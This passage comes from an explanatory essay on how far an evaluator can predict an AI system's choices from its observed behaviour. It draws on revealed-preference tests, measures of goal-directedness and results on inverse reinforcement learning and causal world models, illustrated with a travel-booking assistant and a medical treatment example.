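In the last row, the airline refunds the fare if the strike goes ahead, so the direct flight amounts to half a chance of B and half a chance of C. The evaluator can predict that the assistant will choose the direct flight, even though it has never faced a risky one. She knows it likes B at least as much as a 50% chance of A. By the independence axiom, mixing each of these equally with C preserves the ranking, so half B and half C is at least as good as a 25% chance of A, which is better than a 20% chance.

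The same method works for any two options built from A, B and C. The difference between their expected utilities changes linearly with *b*, so the evaluator only has to check *b* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8. If the same option has the higher expected utility at both values, it also does at every value in between. With more outcomes there are more unknown utilities, but each observed choice still adds one linear inequality. A computer can then check whether any utilities that satisfy all the inequalities would reverse a prediction.

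For the plain choice between a direct flight and a connection, the evaluator can predict the booking unless the chance of making the connection is between 50% and 80%. If she can pose choices herself, asking about a 65% chance would halve that range, and five such questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow it to less than one percentage point.

If *b* is exactly 0.8, the assistant is indifferent at 80% and might book the direct flight next time. So she can predict its choice at 81%, which she has never observed, but strictly speaking she can't predict that it will repeat the choice she observed at 80%.

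### No bookings

Without the two bookings, she can predict almost nothing. *b* could be any number, even above 1 or below 0, so the assistant might book either flight at any chance of connecting. Consistency still rules out some combinations of choices. If the assistant prefers A to C and strictly prefers the direct flight at a 50% chance of connecting, it won't take the connection at 40%. She can use this only if she has already seen one of those two choices.

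Knowing that a system maximises expected utility is therefore useful mainly for predicting some of its choices from others. How much the evaluator can predict this way depends on the number of choices she has seen and on three other things.

One is whether outcomes recur. She could fix a list in which every fare is a separate outcome, so that arriving on time for £181 differs from arriving on time for £182. If the utilities of the two are unrelated, a booking at one fare doesn't help her predict what the assistant will do at the other. She needs a further assumption, such as that the assistant prefers lower fares. Then if it chooses a direct flight at £300 over some gamble, it will also choose one at £250 over the same gamble.

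Another is whether the assistant chooses without error. Suppose it follows the Boltzmann model of noisy choice with β = 5. If *b* is 0.7, it takes the 80% connection about 62% of the time. If *b* is 0.9, it does so about 38% of the time. Seeing it take that connection once would then favour 0.7 over 0.9 by odds of only about 62 to 38, instead of showing that *b* is at most 0.8. The evaluator would need many more bookings to reach the same confidence.

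The last is whether she knows what probabilities the assistant assigns to the outcomes. If it might assign a higher probability to failed connections than the records show, the same bookings are consistent with a wider range of utilities.

### Tests on finite data

Economists studied this kind of inference, mostly with shoppers, long before anyone applied it to AI. They observe a finite number of purchases at various prices and ask whether any stable preferences could explain them all. In 1967 Sydney Afriat gave a complete answer, and in 1982 Hal Varian turned it into a practical test.

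To see how it works, suppose the assistant also has £500 a month to spend on hotel nights and rail tickets. In March a night costs £100 and a ticket costs £50, and it buys four nights and two tickets. In April the two prices are swapped. We assume that its preferences stay the same, that more of either good is better, and that it spends the whole budget. It then has six possible purchases in April:

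| April purchase | Cost at March prices | Consistent with March? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nights, 0 tickets | £1,000 | Yes |
| 8 nights, 1 ticket | £850 | Yes |
| 6 nights, 2 tickets | £700 | Yes |
| 4 nights, 3 tickets | £550 | Yes |
| 2 nights, 4 tickets | £400 | No |
| 0 nights, 5 tickets | £250 | No |

In March, the assistant could have afforded two nights and four tickets with £100 to spare, but it bought four nights and two tickets instead, so it must prefer the latter. In April, four nights and two tickets would cost only £400, so choosing two nights and four tickets instead would contradict that preference. We can therefore rule out two of the six purchases without knowing anything about how the assistant values hotels or trains.

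Varian's general condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A bundle of goods *x* is revealed to be at least as good as a bundle *y* if the shopper bought *x* when *y* was affordable, or if a chain of such purchases links *x* to *y*. The axiom requires that the shopper then never buys *y* when *x* costs strictly less.

Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases meets this condition if and only if some utility function, increasing in every good, makes each purchase the best one affordable at the time. The proof looks for a utility *U* for each purchase and a positive number λ, the value of an extra pound, for each occasion. For every pair of occasions *s* and *t*, these must satisfy

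*U*ₛ ≤ *U*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of purchase *s* at *t*'s prices − cost of purchase *t* at *t*'s prices).

For the inconsistent pair above, the bracket is 400 − 500 in both directions, so each purchase would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

Varian applied the same reasoning to new budgets. The prediction is the set of purchases that would not create a violation, such as the four consistent rows in the table. This set shrinks as the shopper makes more purchases at varied prices. But if nothing in a new budget is relevant to the earlier choices, every purchase remains possible.

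Real shoppers often violate the axiom slightly, so economists also measure how badly they violate it with Afriat's efficiency index, which is 1 when there is no violation. Suppose the assistant did buy two nights and four tickets in April. The violation disappears if we count a bundle as an alternative only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8.

A high index may mean little if the test was easy. A shopper who picked one of the six April purchases at random would pass two times in three. Researchers therefore compare people's results with those of randomly generated choices.

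### How much a theory rules out

In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple way to take the ease of a test into account. His measure of predictive success is

*m* = *r* − *a*,

where *r* is the share of actual observations that a theory fits and *a* is the share of possible observations that it allows. In the April example, *a* is 4/6, or about 0.67. If 95% of a large group of assistants made one of the four consistent purchases, the theory would score 0.95 − 0.67 = 0.28. Random shoppers would give it a score of about 0. So would any behaviour at all if we left the outcomes open, because the theory would then fit every observation and allow every possible one, and 1 − 1 = 0.

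Selten's measure counts only exact fits. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose the data are two numbers between 0 and 1. One theory allows only pairs in which the second number is larger. Another divides the possible pairs into a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Both allow half of all pairs, so Selten's measure treats them as equally restrictive. But every possible pair is very close to one that the chessboard theory allows, so that theory hardly restricts the data.

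Their alternative, restrictiveness, uses approximate fit. They generate many artificial data sets at random, subject to some basic conditions, and fit the theory to each as closely as possible. They then divide its average error by the average error of a simple baseline:

restrictiveness = E[*d*(theory, *f*)] / E[*d*(baseline, *f*)],

where *f* is a random data set and *d* is the distance from it to the closest prediction available. A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1. In the example, the theory with the larger second number scores about 0.30 and the chessboard about 0.02.

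They pair this with completeness, which is the theory's reduction in error on real data relative to the baseline, divided by the largest reduction any prediction could achieve. A good theory scores high on both, because it fits what people do and would not have fitted most other things they might have done.

They applied both measures to an experiment in which 179 people valued 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes. For each gamble, a person named a certainty equivalent, the sure sum they considered as good as the gamble. The baseline predicted that everyone would name the gamble's average payout. In the artificial data, each value had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and better gambles had to have higher values.

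| Theory | Adjustable parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

Prospect theory allows for distorted probabilities, and disappointment aversion gives extra weight to results below the gamble's certainty equivalent. The expected utility figures come from an earlier draft by Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), which averaged the errors slightly differently. The draft's figures for prospect theory were 0.29 and 0.95, so the difference in averaging probably matters little.

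Expected utility therefore ruled out the most, and people did much of what it ruled out. One gamble in the experiment offered a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing. On average, people valued it at 15.16 francs. The version of expected utility in the table gives a prize of *z* francs a utility of *z*^α, so this gamble is worth 20 × 0.95^(1/α) francs. To match 15.16, α must be about 0.19. But someone with that α would sell an even chance of 20 francs for less than half a franc, which hardly anyone would do.

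Much of the 0.81 comes from an assumption beyond consistency, that one curve with one parameter gives the utility of every sum of money. An evaluator who knew only that the assistant maximised expected utility over money could not assume this. Restrictiveness also depends on the choices under study. Prospect theory scores 0.28 on these gambles, but Fudenberg and colleagues found that it scores 0.57 on a set of gambles with three prizes each and 0.83 on a set with six prizes each.

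Completeness also has the drawback of measuring a theory after someone has fitted its parameters to the people in question, whereas the evaluator hopes to predict before any fitting. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, used the same gambles to test something closer to the evaluator's position. On Einsiedler's scale, guessing the midpoint between the two prizes scores 0 and the best possible prediction scores 1.

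| Source of the parameter α | Score for expected utility |
|---|---|
| Random draw between 0.01 and 1 | −0.209 |
| Random draw guided by earlier studies | 0.521 |
| Fitted to people in the experiment | 0.616 |

So someone who knew the form of the theory but picked its parameter at random would do worse than someone who ignored the theory and guessed the midpoint. This is partly because a single draw may be far off. Averaging the predictions from all the random draws lets errors in opposite directions cancel and raises the score to 0.298. The form of the theory therefore carries some information, though by this measure less than half as much as the fitted version.

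Knowledge from earlier studies closed most of the gap, but only for gains. When the same people valued gambles over losses, expected utility scored −0.508 with parameters drawn from earlier studies of losses, but 0.590 with fitted parameters. The best-fitting α was about 1.4, which was very unlikely given the earlier studies. An evaluator who predicts a system's outputs using utilities from similar systems could be wrong in the same way.

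### The intentional stance

We can ask whether the maximiser model predicts a system better than some other description does, instead of asking what the model rules out. Fernandez's contrast between the chess program and the twitching robot relied on this kind of comparison. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance.

Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as rational. We work out what it should believe, given what it can observe, and what it should want, given its situation and purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict a system from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, and the design stance, in which we predict that it will work as its designer intended. He held that we are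 justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

Taking the physical stance towards the travel assistant would mean calculating the effect of every number in the network. With the intentional stance, we might need only to assume that it wants employees to arrive on time. We could also say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but the rule "switch on below 20" predicts the same behaviour just as easily. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* treats even the thermostat as worth describing in terms of goals, while leaving open whether it is really an agent. On that account, the observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance, and will usually find several combinations of beliefs and goals that fit.

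A fair test of whether a system is an agent needs a specific alternative. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues used "devices", systems that respond to inputs without pursuing a goal. Their method assigns probabilities to many possible goals, favouring simpler ones, and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal but sometimes acts at random. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than a device.

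### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right with equal chance. It can tell where the cheese is, and it moves one way or the other. We suppose that cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. The score compares the mouse's actual moves with those of a Boltzmann chooser that has these utilities. For a single decision with *n* options,

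MEG(π, *U*) = max over β of E[log π_β(*D* | *S*) − log(1/*n*)].

Here π is the mouse's real policy, *S* is the situation, *D* is the move it makes, and π_β(*D* | *S*) is the probability the Boltzmann model gives that move. The expectation is over the real mouse's moves. Maximising over β lets the model match how reliably the mouse reaches the cheese, so a clumsy mouse can still count as somewhat goal-directed. The Boltzmann form is justified because it is the most random of all policies that obtain cheese equally often, so using it adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond its rate of success.

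If a mouse always reaches the cheese, the model with β at infinity assigns a probability of 1 to each move the mouse makes, and log 1 is 0. Guessing at random would assign each move a probability of 1/2, so the score is 0 − log(1/2) = log 2, or about 0.69.

If the mouse reaches the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, which gives the model an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese too. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

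| Mouse | Reaches the cheese | Score for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards it | 100% | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always moves left | 50% | 0 |
| Always moves away from it | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as the one that seeks it because β can be negative. The paper points out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because halving β cancels it out. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the gains from each, so ten two-way choices could score as much as 10 log 2, and scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

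When we don't know the system's utilities, we choose a set of candidate utility functions 𝒰 and take the highest score:

MEG(π, 𝒰) = max over *U* in 𝒰 of MEG(π, *U*).

If the candidates depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three: it likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care.

The evaluator learns more from this than from the bare as-if claim. A mouse with a fixed response to each position of the cheese has four possible policies: towards it, away from it, always left and always right. If we know only that the mouse maximises some expected utility, all four remain possible. If we know that it scores log 2 for cheese, only two remain, and we can tell which is right by observing a single move. The score rules out the other policies because it was calculated from the mouse's behaviour in the first place.

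MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier set of events, it must score at least as high for those events as for the distant outcome. This could save an evaluator some work. If the travel assistant were steering towards something next year, it would also look goal-directed about what happens tomorrow, provided she measured everything through which tomorrow affects next year.

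They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top edge and wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero, as it should. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for the true goal fell because more policies would now have done well by luck. Its score stayed high when the goal was treated as unknown. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it actually had. The goal that best predicts a system can therefore differ from the one it was given.

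### What the score leaves out

The main weakness of the score as a comparative test is that it compares the maximiser model only with random guessing. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model predicts better than the best available alternative. The mouse that always reaches the cheese scores log 2, but the rule "move towards the smell" predicts it just as well. The mouse that always moves left scores 0 for cheese, because cheese has nothing to do with what it does, yet the rule "move left" predicts it perfectly.

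The score also depends on which variables the utilities may refer to. If they may refer to the mouse's own moves, the mouse that always goes left gets the highest possible score for the goal of going left. This is Shah's construction again, and MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting the evaluator leave the system's actions out of the list of variables. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model for the text it produces would reveal little. An evaluator would do better to score the travel assistant for arrivals and costs than for the words in its messages. But if she leaves out something the assistant does pursue, such as the airline's profits, the score may be misleadingly low.

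The score also has practical limits. Calculating it requires running various policies in the system's environment, not just watching the system, and may take too much computation in complex settings. If a neural network represents the unknown utilities, the search may miss the best ones, so the result is only a lower bound. The score describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment.

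In 2025 Tom Everitt, one of the measure's authors, and a different group of colleagues published an evaluation of goal-directedness in large language models. It tests how fully a model uses its abilities when someone gives it a goal, so there is no need to search for an unknown one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which cites the measure, takes its title from the worry that a system's goal-directedness depends on the observer. The score for the mouse that always moves left does depend on the observer, since it is 0 if the observer lists only cheese and log 2 if the observer lists the mouse's moves.

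## Recovering beliefs and goals from behaviour, and applying them in new settings

The predictions in the previous section relied on the assistant using the stated chances. If it doesn't, the evaluator has to infer both its probabilities and its utilities from its behaviour. Can she do this, and if she finds probabilities and utilities that fit the behaviour she has seen, will they still predict its choices when circumstances change?

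### A bet on the weather

Suppose the evaluator offers the assistant two bets. One adds £10 to its travel budget if it rains tomorrow, and the other adds £10 if it stays dry. The assistant is indifferent between them.

The system might be indifferent between the two bets because it gives rain a probability of 1/2. It might instead give rain a probability of 1/4 and value money three times as much when it rains, perhaps because the budget tends to run out on wet days, when everyone wants a taxi. If a pound has a utility of 1 on a dry day and 3 on a wet day, a £10 bet on rain is worth 1/4 × 10 × 3 = 7.5, and a £10 bet on dry weather is worth 3/4 × 10 × 1 = 7.5.

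Changing the stakes doesn't help her decide between the two explanations. A bet that pays *x* pounds if it rains and *y* pounds if it doesn't is worth 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* on the first explanation and 0.75*x* + 0.75*y* on the second. The second value is always 1.5 times the first, so both explanations rank all such bets in the same order. Choices depend only on the product of a state's probability and the utilities in that state, and we can raise one and lower the other without changing the product.

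Now suppose the company starts paying for taxis separately, so that a pound in the budget is worth 1 in any weather. The evaluator offers £20 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry.

| Explanation | £20 if it rains | £10 if it stays dry | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain has a probability of 1/2 | 10 | 5 | Bets on rain |
| Rain has a probability of 1/4 | 5 | 7.5 | Bets on dry weather |

The two explanations now make opposite predictions, and the evaluator could not have worked out which was right from any bet of this kind that she saw before the change. Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities only because it assumes that a prize is equally valuable in every state. She would need an independent reason to think this is true of the assistant.

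*Formalising the intentional stance 1* points out that, when we observe a system's choices, we need to know its beliefs to infer its preferences, and its preferences to infer its beliefs. In one example, a system wants to succeed at least once. Its first move succeeds with probability 0.9, leading to situation X, and otherwise fails, leading to situation Y. The system can't tell which situation it is in, and must then choose between A, which succeeds in X, and B, which succeeds in Y. It should always choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer could easily assume that it values every success equally, and so wrongly conclude that it considers Y more likely than X.

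In that framework, requiring the system's beliefs to change sensibly as it receives evidence doesn't narrow down the combinations of beliefs and goal that could explain its behaviour. Any combination that makes the whole policy optimal at the start has an updated version that makes the rest of the policy optimal later. The same uncertainty affects preferences that researchers infer from language models' play in games. A model that makes generous offers may care about the other player, or may just expect that player to refuse a low offer.

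### Many rewards for one policy

Machine learning researchers study a related problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards and learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the task is to work out the rewards from the policy. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

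Most of this work assumes that the observer and the system both know how the environment responds to each action. That removes the uncertainty about beliefs, but many rewards still fit the observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this when they formally introduced the problem in 2000. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to several models of how a system chooses.

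Suppose the travel assistant buys a ticket at one step, the employee arrives at the next, and γ is 0.9. Here are two reward functions:

- It gets 100 points when the employee arrives, and nothing for anything else.
- It gets 45 points for buying a ticket and 50 when the employee arrives. It loses 5 for each step in which it holds on to an unused ticket, and 50 if it cancels one.

Under the first, buying a ticket and sending the employee is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. Under the second, it is worth 45 + 0.9 × 50 = 90. If the employee waits one extra step before travelling, the first total is 81 and the second is 45 − 4.5 + 40.5 = 81. Buying a ticket and cancelling it is worth 0 under both. The totals match for every plan that begins without a ticket, so an assistant that gets credit for buying tickets behaves exactly like one that gets credit only for arrivals.

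The general recipe, which Ng and two colleagues described in 1999, is called potential shaping. We choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state *s*, with 0 for states in which the task is over, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

In the example, Φ is 50 when the assistant holds a ticket and 0 otherwise. After discounting, the system loses as much on leaving a state as it gained on entering it. Over a whole plan, these amounts cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan.

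Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, distinguish how ambiguous the data leave the reward function from how much ambiguity a particular use can tolerate. We can make a prediction without knowing which reward function is correct if all those that fit the data give the same prediction. For example, an evaluator who has seen the assistant's full policy in one setting can use either list of rewards above to work out its best actions in that setting.

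They also found that noisy choices can reveal more about a system's preferences than perfect ones, which show only which action is best. A system that follows the Boltzmann model makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, so its mistakes also show how much better one option is than the other. This inference depends on the noise having that form and on the evaluator knowing β.

### When the setting changes

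Predictions for a new setting are much less secure, because different goals can explain the same choices. Suppose the connection works 80% of the time, and the assistant always prefers the cheap flight to a direct flight worth 5 points. The assistant may get 10 points if the employee arrives and 0 if he misses the meeting, which makes the cheap flight worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Or it may get 7.5 points if he arrives and 10 if he misses the meeting, which also makes the cheap flight worth 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.

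If the airline's flights run late so often that the connection works only 20% of the time, the cheap flight is worth 2 points to the first assistant and 9.5 to the second. The first assistant switches to the direct flight, while the second, which slightly prefers missed meetings, keeps booking the cheap one.

This kind of change, which Skalse and colleagues call a redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. It can give an action the wrong value even when the setting barely changes. If the assistant got −192 points for an arrival and 808 for a missed meeting, the cheap flight would still be worth 8 points at an 80% chance of connecting, but 18 at 79%.

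Skalse and Abate prove a general version. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose an observer knows a system's policy in one environment, and the system is either optimal or noisy in one of the standard ways. Whatever the policy is, some of the reward functions that fit it are at distance 1 from each other in a second environment if the transition probabilities there differ in even one state.

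A change in the discount factor has the same effect, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. We can see why from the two lists of rewards. Suppose the assistant could also arrange a video call, which is worth 60 points at once and ends the task. With γ at 0.9, the trip is worth 90 points on both lists, so the assistant prefers it. Now suppose a new version has the same rewards but is more impatient, with γ at 0.5. On the first list the trip is worth 50 points, so it arranges the call. On the second the trip is worth 45 + 25 = 70 points, so it buys the ticket.

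These theorems are about guarantees, and don't imply that a reward function learned in one setting will usually fail in the next. Nobody would suspect an assistant of getting 808 points for a missed meeting, but the evaluator needs background knowledge to exclude this reward function, because it fits the data perfectly. If she can assume that arriving is always better than missing the meeting, she can also exclude the 7.5 and 10.

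### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the system chooses well given its beliefs and goals, or makes mistakes of a known kind. Suppose the travel assistant accepts tight connections on Mondays that it refuses on other days. It may give cost more weight on Mondays, or its Monday timetable may be out of date. If the company corrects the timetable, the assistant's bookings will change in the second case but not in the first.

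Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour alone can do to separate goals from mistakes. They describe a person with a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer who knows the policy π is looking for a pair that satisfies *p*(*R*) = π, and for any reward function at all there is a planner that completes the pair. If the assistant reliably gets people to meetings, for example, then all of these fit:

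| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| People arrive on time | Chooses good ways to reach its goal |
| People miss their meetings | Chooses the ways that a good planner with the opposite goal would |
| To take exactly the actions it takes | Takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward |
| None | Takes the same actions whatever its goal |

The third row is Shah's construction again. The second reverses both the goal and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out.

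The usual remedy when too many theories fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and goal by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any such program also specifies the policy, because applying the planner to the goal gives the policy. A few more lines of code then produce the third or fourth row, so those rows can never be much longer than the shortest description that fits. The second row adds little more than two minus signs to the first. Preferring the simplest pair therefore doesn't let us distinguish a goal from its opposite, and it may lead us to choose the empty descriptions in the last two rows over the sensible one.

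They give reasons to expect that the sensible description is longer for people, but they don't prove it. The description would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It is less clear that this applies to a learned system, whose errors might be simpler or stranger.

The argument is also less damaging for the evaluator than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and they point out that she can then predict every action perfectly. They are concerned with a machine that tries to serve a person's real interests. The first two rows of the table give the same prediction in every setting, as long as neither the goal nor the planner changes.

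The difference between the rows matters when the planning or the goal changes. If the company upgrades the assistant's planning but not its goal, the assistant in the first row gets more people to their meetings, while the one in the second row might start making people miss them. The difference also matters when the evaluator has seen only part of the policy. The fourth row doesn't help her predict the rest, because its planner is just a list of what the assistant does.

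### Adding assumptions and settings

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because we constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree.

An evaluator who knows that the assistant maximises expected utility, given its own beliefs and goals, already has one such assumption. It excludes the inept planner in the second row but not the third row. It also allows for mistakes caused by false beliefs, since an assistant with an out-of-date timetable can maximise expected utility and still choose bad connections. She then faces the same difficulty as with the bet on rain.

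Some researchers have used more detailed models of people that include particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards. Shah and several colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data first and the rewards afterwards, but found serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate report a 2021 study in which a wrong model of the chooser led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and a less wrong one led to smaller errors. This suggests that an imperfect model can still be useful, but nobody has a well-tested list of the biases of learned systems to start from.

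Another reply is to watch the system in several settings. Seeing the assistant's choices at both an 80% and a 20% chance of connecting would distinguish between the two reward functions in the cheap-flight example. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh argued in 2016 that if an observer could see a system's optimal policy under every possible way the environment might respond, the only remaining ambiguity would be the harmless choice of a zero point and a unit. Skalse and colleagues add that different kinds of data from a single environment tend to leave the same ambiguities, so data from several environments may help more.

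We can infer a system's beliefs and goals from its behaviour and use them to predict its outputs in new settings only if the system is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching a system in more settings need not separate its goals from its mistakes, because different combinations of goals and mistakes can fit its behaviour in all of them.

### When the evaluator knows the goal

The work on rewards mostly takes the system's picture of the world as known and its goal as unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, do the reverse. They ask what an observer can predict about a competent system in a new setting when she knows its goal and has seen it at work, but doesn't know its world model. They make three main assumptions:

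1. The observer can see the system's utility. The data include a number *Y* between 0 and 1 for how well each case turned out, and this is what the system cares about.
2. The system chooses whatever gives the highest expected *Y* according to its world model.
3. The world model matches the training setting. For every decision the system could make there, it assigns the right probability to each combination of results. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.

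They also assume that the observer has seen every decision often enough to know these probabilities exactly.

The world model is represented as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable's value in terms of other variables and some unobserved factors. To predict the effect of setting a variable to a fixed value, we replace its equation with that value and leave the other equations unchanged. The system doesn't have to contain these equations, so long as it behaves as though it did.

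Grounding guarantees only that the system is right about what all its decisions would do in the training setting. Two world models can give the same predictions there but differ on what would happen if someone intervened.

### The medical example

Suppose an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease, 0 and 1, to maximise the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1. If the AI now treats patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1, which treatment will it choose?

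There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the evaluator can tell apart. The table shows the result of treatment 0 first and treatment 1 second, where 1 means that the patient gets better and 0 means that he doesn't.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results | Results with the drug, model A | Results with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
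| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Treatment 1 looks better on the training data, where it works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 works for 40%. Among patients whose blood pressure is already 1, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half. So we might expect the AI to choose treatment 1 once everyone's blood pressure is 1.

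The system will choose treatment 1 if its world model is model A, which gives success rates of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1. If it has model B, the rates are 0.8 and 0.4, and it will choose treatment 0. Both models fit the training data exactly. They match on patient types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change those patients' blood pressure, and differ only on the other three types, whom nobody has ever seen with a blood pressure of 1.

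We can use this to work out the most the evaluator could learn from the data. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and their results are known. Treatment 0 works for half of them, or 20% of all patients, and treatment 1 works for all of them, or 40%. For the other 60% of patients, each treatment might work for everyone or for no one. With the drug, the AI could therefore assign treatment 0 any success rate from 0.2 to 0.8, and treatment 1 any rate from 0.4 to 1.

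Bellot and colleagues call the difference between the two rates in the AI's model the AI's preference gap. The gap is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in favour of treatment 1 and at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 in favour of treatment 0. The evaluator would need the first bound to be above zero to rule out treatment 0, and the second to be above zero to rule out treatment 1. Both are negative, so she can't rule out either treatment.

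Before seeing the data, the evaluator knew only that the gap in favour of treatment 1 was between −1 and 1. Now she knows that it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Most of that range favours treatment 1, but she can't turn this into a probability without deciding how likely the various world models are, and the theory doesn't specify these likelihoods. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation of their approach.

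### Ruling out decisions

A system is weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best under any world model that fits the system's observed behaviour. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if she can rule out the dangerous decision.

Theorem 1 gives the exact condition when someone will fix certain variables at known values *z*. Let *c* be whatever the system sees before it decides. Among the training cases in which it makes decision *d*, let *q* be the share in which the variables had the values *z*, let *r* be the share in which they had those values and the system also saw *c*, and let *m* be the average of *Y* in the cases that *r* counts. The lowest expected utility that the system could assign to *d* in the new setting is

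L(*d*) = *mr* / (*r* + 1 − *q*),

and the highest is

H(*d*) = (*mr* + 1 − *q*) / (*r* + 1 − *q*).

The observer can rule out a decision *d** if and only if some other decision *d* at its worst is still better than *d** at its best, that is, L(*d*) − H(*d**) > 0.

The term 1 − *q* is the share of training cases in which the variables had some value other than *z*, so she never saw what *z* would have done in those cases. We get the lowest figure by assuming that *z* would have led to the worst possible outcome in all of them, and the highest by assuming that it would have led to the best possible. In the medical example, the AI sees nothing about a patient before it decides, so *r* equals *q* and the denominators are 1. For treatment 0, L is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and H is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, as before.

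This shows that the evaluator could not have succeeded in the medical example, whatever the results had been. Only 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 in training. Even if treatment 1 had worked for all of them and treatment 0 for none, treatment 1's success rate could have been as low as 0.4 and treatment 0's as high as 0.6. When the system sees no context and its decisions don't affect the variable that someone is going to fix, the evaluator can succeed only if that variable already had the new value in more than half of the training cases.

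The evaluator can succeed when the conditions are more familiar. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients already have a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 works for 80 of those 90 and treatment 0 for 20 of them. With the drug, treatment 1 would work for at least 80 of the 100 patients and treatment 0 for at most 30. Treatment 1 is therefore better under every world model that fits the data, so the evaluator can predict that the AI will choose it.

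### Vague changes and extra training settings

The evaluator may know that something about blood pressure will be different without knowing what. Theorem 3 covers the case in which the system learns only that some variables will behave differently. In that case, the evaluator can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data were, and the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

We can see this in the table of patient types. The AI might believe that for each patient there is one blood pressure at which treatment 0 works and treatment 1 fails, and that the change will give every patient that blood pressure. We can fill in the unobserved results so that this belief fits the training data. We can also fill them in so that the opposite belief fits it, that treatment 1 will work for everyone and treatment 0 for no one.

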